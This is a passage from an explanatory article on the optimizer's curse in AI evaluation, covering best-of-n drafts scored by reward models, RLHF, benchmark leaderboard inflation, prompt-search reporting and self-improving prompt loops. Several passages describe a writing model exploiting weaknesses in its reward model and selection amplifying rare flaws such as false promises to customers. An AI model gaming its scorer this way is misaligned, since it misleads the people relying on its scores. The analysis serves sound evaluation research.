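The calculation assumes the same flaw rate for every letter. Suppose instead that the flaw appears in a tenth of the drafts for 1% of the letters and never in the rest, so the overall rate is still one in 1,000. With four drafts, 0.34% of all letters get a flawed reply, and with sixteen, 0.81% do. Both figures are lower than with a uniform flaw rate. But customers who send one of the vulnerable letters get a false promise 34% of the time with four drafts and 81% with sixteen. Someone who knew how to write such a letter could provoke the flaw on purpose.

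The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate, from a decline at n = 512, of how often such answers would spoil choices among a few. Suppose wrong answers with unbeatable scores caused the whole fall from 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K and were equally common on every problem. They would then make up about one answer in 5,000 and spoil 0.3% of choices among sixteen. On BigBench-Hard, the fall from 17.3% to 1.7% would require about one such answer in 220, which would spoil 7% of choices among sixteen and 1.8% of choices among four. If such answers were much more common on some problems than on others, they would do more damage at small n, because the worst-affected problems would fail first.

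### Does even weak optimisation make failure likelier?

Some writers on AI safety would object to relying on a small n. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and concludes that trying to optimise a measure of success, "however weakly", makes the optimiser more likely to miss its real target. Worley is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, and argues that people who pick the design that looks best aligned with human values will end up with one that diverges from those values.

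The claim is false in general if missing the target means getting a worse result than without selection. In the normal model, choosing the better-scored of two drafts raises the average true value by 0.40 points, and most of the measurements at small n also show an improvement. The optimizer's curse implies only that the result will fall short of its score, and Worley gives no further premise that would make it worse than a random pick.

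The claim is true if the goal is to pick the best option available. Software that writes only one draft always sends its best draft, while software that writes two sends the worse one a quarter of the time. The letters are still better on average with two drafts, so sometimes sending the worse one is no reason to write fewer.

The claim is also true of rare flaws that earn top scores, since choosing the better of even two drafts almost doubles their frequency. Worley assumes that an AGI will bring either great benefits or catastrophe, with little in between. If a failure is hundreds of times as bad as an ordinary success is good, this increase in frequency is a reason to avoid selection, provided that such a flaw exists and the scorer rewards it. But a failure that becomes four times as likely may still be unlikely, and Worley's conclusion that such methods will "reliably" produce a diverging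 AGI would require far stronger selection than a choice among a few designs.

Other versions of the argument also assume strong optimisation. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, concerns a powerful agent that seeks out cases where the proxy exceeds the true value. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* predicts failure "in the limit of optimization pressure" and acknowledges that people who expect slower progress hope to notice and correct divergence along the way. Maier and colleagues argue that, without a mathematical description of a proxy's errors, nobody can distinguish them from errors that cause collapse under strong optimisation. None of these arguments implies that choosing the best-scored of four answers makes the result worse.

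In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reader objects to models in which error and true value are independent. The reader argues that people usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and that elsewhere it may be unrelated or even opposed to true value. This is another reason weak and strong selection differ. A choice among four drafts mostly stays in ordinary situations, because the model writes each draft without any pressure from the score. A choice among 60,000 can turn up texts that the model almost never writes.

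The case for a small n is therefore good for average quality, if better answers to the same prompt tend to score higher. It is weak for rare, serious errors. The company has to look for these separately, ideally among the top-scored drafts, where they are concentrated.

### When the writing model has trained on the same scorer

The reassurance about ordinary drafts disappears if the developers have already trained the writing model to please the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their preferences. They then adjust the writing model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without that restraint, the survey warns, the writing model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead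 of improving. Formally, the training maximises

average score − τ × (divergence from the original model).

The best possible solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/τ). If τ is 1, the original drafts average 6.0, and true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 1 point, training raises the average score to 8.0 and the average true value to 7.0. A draft picked at random is now overrated by 1 point on average, even before the software compares drafts. If we ignore the scale's upper limit, the best-scored of four drafts has an average score of 9.46 and an average true value of 7.73.

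Selection still adds 0.73 points of real quality in this example, but the winner's score now overstates its quality by 1.73 points instead of 0.73. A company that shrank the winner's score halfway toward the new average of 8.0 would expect a quality of 8.73, which is one point too high. To correct the estimate, it would have to shrink the score halfway toward 6.0, the average before training, but it may not have that figure if it bought the model ready-made.

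Training may make rare flaws far more common. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely, but training has no such limit. With τ at 1, an answer that scores three points higher than another becomes about 20 times as likely relative to it. Wahi adds that training can bring out behaviour so rare in the original model that no practical number of draws would have found it. If training raised the frequency of false promises from one letter in 1,000 to one in 50, the best of four drafts would contain a false promise 7.8% of the time, and the best of sixteen 27.6% of the time.

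The formula log n − (n − 1)/n leaves all of this out, because it measures distance from the model that writes the drafts, however that model was trained. Adding the divergence from training wouldn't give a reliable measure of risk either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, the usual training method, moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same rise in score. A company that buys a trained model can instead read a large sample of its unselected answers to see how often a flaw occurs, then multiply that rate by n to get an upper limit on how often the answer chosen from n drafts will have the flaw.

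## Selecting prompts and models by benchmark score

A company that sends AI-written letters has to choose an AI model and an instruction, or prompt, to give it, as well as choosing among drafts. Companies usually compare models and prompts on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Each model or prompt is a candidate. Its score is the share of the test tasks it gets right, and its true value is the share it would get right among all tasks of that kind. The tasks used to make the choice are the selection set, and tasks that play no part in it are held-out data.

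A company may use the same model or prompt for thousands of letters, so a bad pick affects many more customers than it would in best-of-n, which makes a new choice for each letter.

### The top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much of the leading scores is luck. "SOTA" means "state of the art". Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In early 2026 its leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model together with the software that runs it. Two entries shared the lead with 79.2%.

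With 500 tasks, a score near 79% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If all 173 entries were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would be almost 5 points too high on average. The actual overestimate should be much smaller, because the entries differ in ability and share part of their error by tending to fail the same hard tasks.

To estimate how much selection inflates the top score, Xu and colleagues draw a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, allowing repeats, and rank the entries again on that sample. They record how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark, and average this excess over 5,000 samples. Scores on fewer tasks have larger errors, so the researchers multiply the average by √(m/N), where m is the number of tasks in each sample and N is the number in the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, m is 268 and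 the factor is 0.73, so an average excess of about 1.2 points becomes a correction of 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' scores to 78.3%.

The sample has to contain fewer tasks than the benchmark. Two equally good entries will usually differ by a few tasks through luck, and using a full-sized sample means treating that difference as real. In a smaller sample, the errors are large compared with the difference, so the leader changes more often from sample to sample, as it should when the entries are equally good. However, smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect.

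A simulation with two models shows both effects. If their true accuracies are 50.0% and 50.5%, the higher of their scores on 500 tasks averages 51.5%, about 1.2 points above the winner's true accuracy. The correction reduces this gap to 0.2 points. If the true accuracies are 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins and its score is almost unbiased, but the correction still subtracts about 0.2 points.

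Xu and colleagues applied the correction to 14 benchmarks, and it lowered the top score by more than a point on seven of them. The corrections ranged from 0.09 points, on a benchmark with 988 tasks, to 3.86 points, on one with 50. To check the method, they repeatedly split each benchmark in half, picked the top entry on one half and scored it again on the other. The first score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before correction, and the remaining error averaged 0.73 points. Half a benchmark produces about 1.4 times the inflation of a whole one, so the inflation on the published leaderboards is smaller than 2.38 points.

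The leaders may still be good choices. In the simulation with accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse model wins 43% of the time, but it is only half a point less accurate, so the average regret is 0.2 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the random samples, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in the leading group because the data can't separate them clearly. A company that picks one of the two leaders probably loses little accuracy, but paying much more for a leader than for another entry in the group would be a mistake.

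The inflation matters more to someone who wants to know whether models are improving. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points of luck. The correction covers only the luck that comes from having a limited number of tasks. A score can also be too high because the model was trained on the test questions or its developers adjusted it to do well on the benchmark, and resampling the tasks can't detect either problem.

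### Reporting the result of a prompt search

After choosing a model, the company might search for a good prompt with software that generates many prompts, scores them on test questions and keeps the best few. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for reporting how well the result of such a search will perform.

After the search has ended, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a new pool of questions into two halves. Scores on one half determine each prompt's weight, and scores on the other half measure how well the weighted mixture performs. SIREN repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. As in the split-sample proof, no question serves both purposes within a split. SIREN also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the choice and the measurement.

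Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 openly available models, two kinds of search and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The shortlists had six or ten prompts. For comparison, they also took the highest score on the whole pool without correcting for the optimizer's curse. Depending on the subject and the kind of search, this score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of it.

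However, the reference value is what SIREN's own weighting rule would achieve, and that rule weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally. Each prompt's weight is proportional to e^(score), with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt that answers 40% of the questions correctly gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that answers 30%. The reference value is therefore close to the average for the whole shortlist. The highest-scoring prompt should beat that average partly because it really is better, so much of the apparent inflation may be a real difference in quality.

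Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation errors with differences between the rules. When they compared each estimate with how its own rule performed on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Each correctly indicated whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 165 of the 176 cases. The highest score had been correct in only 109 when judged against the common reference.

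Choosing the highest-scoring prompt worked well in that test, probably because the pools contained more than 1,100 questions, so luck had little effect on how the ten prompts ranked. SIREN's clearer advantage is in its confidence intervals. In simulations with nearly equal candidates, its 95% intervals contained the right value at least 93.7% of the time with the softer weighting, but only 89.8% of the time when it always chose the top scorer.

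### Keeping a rewrite if it scores better

Choosing from a shortlist is often one step in a longer process. An AI model can rewrite its own instruction, keep the new version if it scores better than the old one, and repeat. In October 2026, Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft studied this process in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, a model writes four new versions of the current instruction, which they call the incumbent. The software scores all four on the selection set and replaces the incumbent with the best one only if it scores higher than the incumbent.

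For each rewrite,

measured gain = true gain + error in the rewrite's score − error in the incumbent's score.

If the software uses new test items in every round, both errors average zero before selection. But it accepts a rewrite only when the measured gain is positive, so every accepted change looks like an improvement, even though some are harmful. Suppose a rewrite is worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the error in its measured gain. The software accepts it 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

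Hu and Tang prove that performance can fall steadily in this way. In their extreme case, every rewrite is equally harmful, so the test results differ only by luck. The next table assumes that every rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points. The error in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 8 points with 16 test items and 2 points with 256, which is typical of the experiments described below. For simplicity, the table treats the four errors as independent, although they share the error in the incumbent's score.

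| Test items | Rewrites per round | Rounds in which one is accepted | Average gain shown by an accepted rewrite | Average true change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 40% | +5.7 | −0.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 87% | +7.5 | −1.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 50% | +1.2 | −1.0 |

After five rounds, each with four rewrites and 16 new items, true accuracy would fall by almost 9 points, while the recorded gains would add up to about 33. Writing more rewrites speeds up the decline, just as adding worthless drafts did in the standard letter example. The company would do best to keep its original instruction.

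The decline depends on the rewrites being harmful and hard to tell apart. If some are much better than others, choosing the one with the highest score also selects for quality, as it does among the four drafts. Hu and Tang had to measure the true effects of real rewrites to find out whether they meet these conditions.

### What the rewrites really did

Hu and Tang used small versions of Alibaba's openly available Qwen models on three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types. In Banking77, it sorts messages from bank customers into 77 types, and in GSM8K, it solves the school math problems used in the best-of-n experiments. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." The model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four of its mistakes before writing new versions of the instruction.

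In one group of runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The first round often helped. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites beat the one-sentence instruction. In later rounds, 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the rewrites changed these figures little.

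Hu and Tang pre-registered the main experiment, writing down their hypotheses and tests before the runs began. The experiment covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each size of selection set and 20 rounds per run. The software reused the same selection set throughout a run, as most such systems do. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set gave more accurate scores without giving the model more information. The table shows results for keep-if-better selection, in percentage points. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

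| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Final score too high by, 16 items | Final score too high by, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four rows and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

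The larger set improved the choice of instructions only on TREC. On GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and on Banking77 neither set led to a real gain. On TREC, even the runs with 16 items improved accuracy by about 14 points, although their final scores were about 17 points too high. Scores were badly inflated both on TREC, where accuracy improved, and on Banking77, where it did not, so only held-out data could show whether there was a real gain.

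The predicted decline did not appear reliably. In three earlier, exploratory runs on Banking77 with 16 items, accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points, but this was not statistically significant. In the eight pre-registered runs it fell by 0.6 points, and only four of the eight ended below their starting point. Scores on the selection set rose by an average of 12.5 points in these eight runs, giving a false impression of progress.

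### How reuse can lock in a lucky instruction

The proof of steady decline assumes new test items in every round, but the experiments reused the same ones. An instruction that became the incumbent partly through luck therefore keeps its lucky score for as long as the software uses those items.

Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it got 12 of the 16 items right, a score of 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% is better, but unless it also happens to suit those 16 items, it will score 65% on average and look 10 points worse. The incumbent's luck raises the score a rewrite needs to replace it, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. Lock-in keeps out harmful rewrites as well as helpful ones, which may be why accuracy didn't fall steadily in the pre-registered runs. The effect is weaker when a rewrite is so similar to the incumbent that it benefits from the same lucky items.

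The results fit this explanation. Hu and Tang's model predicts how much an accepted gain should overstate the true gain when the test items are new. In the first round, when the items were new, accepted gains with 16 items were too high by 9.1 points on average, against a prediction of 9.0, although predictions for individual models and tasks were off by several points. Once the incumbent was an instruction selected on the same items, later accepted gains were too high by only 5.2 points, against a prediction of 9.7 for new items. These overstatements still accumulated, so the error in the final instruction's score is the sum of the overstatements from every round, plus any error in the starting instruction's score.

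It is harder to say whether lock-in made the model miss real improvements. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out data, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on held-out data fell only to 16%. But most of those apparent improvements were less than 1.8 points, within the error of a 600-item test, and only 2.3% of the late rewrites were better by more than that.

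Drawing new items in every round would prevent lock-in, and Hu and Tang tested this on TREC with three runs of each kind. With new items, the software accepted 33 rewrites instead of 16, and a larger share of them were harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the software reused items. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the runs with new items also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from. Still, the result suggests that new items may not improve the choice, even though they remove one source of error from the scores.

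### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most rewrites are harmful, it seems sensible to demand more than a slightly higher score. The Bayesian rule is to accept the rewrite with the highest posterior mean gain, provided that it is above zero. When the errors are independent, this amounts to a threshold:

accept if measured gain > −μ × V/B,

where μ is the average true gain of a rewrite, B the variance of true gains and V the variance of the errors. Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 7 points on average, and their true gains have a standard deviation of 7 points. With 16 items and an error of 8 points, the threshold is 9.1 points. One item is worth 6.25 points, so a rewrite has to get at least two more items right than the incumbent. With 256 items and an error of 2 points, the threshold is only 0.6 points.

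With these numbers and 16 new items per round, keeping the best of four rewrites whenever it scores better lowers true accuracy by an average of 0.45 points per round, while the Bayesian threshold raises it by 0.49 points. Hu and Tang found a similar contrast when they replayed single decisions with new sets of 16 items. Keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better lost 0.47 points per decision. A Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the rewrites the Bayesian rule accepted were still harmful.

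The advantage disappeared over whole runs that reused items. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule, whose prior came from separate pilot runs, ended an average of 2.1 points behind keep-if-better (95% confidence interval from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better). Another rule picked the rewrite that scored best on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. It ended 1.6 points behind, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

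A conventional significance test did even worse on TREC. With 16 items, a rewrite that corrected four mistakes and added none would fail the test. In eight runs with the smaller model, only two changes passed, and the final gain was 7.4 points lower than with keep-if-better. With the larger model, the final gain was 12.3 points lower.

Lock-in may explain why rules that work for single decisions fail in long runs. New instructions are already hard to accept when the incumbent has a luckily high score, and a stricter rule makes them harder still to accept. Strict rules can also block the early rewrites that bring large real gains. An unsuitable prior may have contributed to the failure of the Bayesian rule, which did worst on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run.

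### Newer models and two prompt optimizers

The pre-registered runs used models from 2024 and very poor starting instructions, so Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a competent starting instruction. With 16 items, the measured gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 were real. Hu and Tang had planned four runs of each kind and added four more after seeing the results, so they treat the combined tests as exploratory.

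They also tested two widely available prompt optimizers. GEPA uses a model to analyze its errors and write new instructions, then returns the instructions that score best on a selection set reused throughout the run. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed collection of instructions, then searches among them. The table shows gains in points, averaged over five runs. GEPA was limited to 1,000 scored answers per run.

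| Optimizer and task | Measured gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 items, about half of GEPA's apparent gain was real. The final instruction's score was 14.1 points too high, and the starting instruction happened to score 5.5 points too low on the same items, which further inflated the apparent gain. These results don't cast doubt on the improvements in GEPA's original paper, which were measured on separate test sets.

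GEPA's true gains were about the same with either selection set, even though the smaller set inflated the scores so much. Scoring each instruction on 16 items instead of 256 let the software try many more instructions within the same budget, and the extra search apparently made up for the less accurate scores. MIPROv2 had nearly the same instructions to choose from with either set, so the smaller set had no such advantage, and on TREC the larger set almost doubled the true gain. A company with a fixed budget therefore can't assume that the most accurate scores will lead to the best prompt.

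### Checking the gain with 64 new items

The company can measure the total gain separately, whatever rule the software uses to accept changes. Hu and Tang propose an audit that scores only the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used in the selection. The audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 needed to score the rewrites in a run with 16 items.

The table compares several ways of estimating the gain, tested on 151 runs with 16 selection items. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and both columns are in points.

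| Estimate of the gain | Average overstatement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the selection set | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage, no new items | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement, but its estimates were still off by up to 8.5 points for particular models and tasks. It compares each accepted rewrite with the others from the same round, so it can't detect luck in the incumbent's score, which affects all four comparisons equally. The audit measures that luck directly.

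An audit with 64 items is still imprecise. Its typical error is 5.7 points, about as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. It can detect a false gain of 20 points, but establishing a real gain of 2 or 3 points would take a few hundred items. Like any second score, the audit score also becomes biased if the company uses it to choose between finished instructions.

Hu and Tang studied only short written instructions on tasks where a program can check the answer, using models with at most 27 billion parameters. They didn't test AI agents or programming tasks. An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, which adds noise to its score. If that noise differs between candidates and their true values vary as much as before, the winner's score will be further above its true value.
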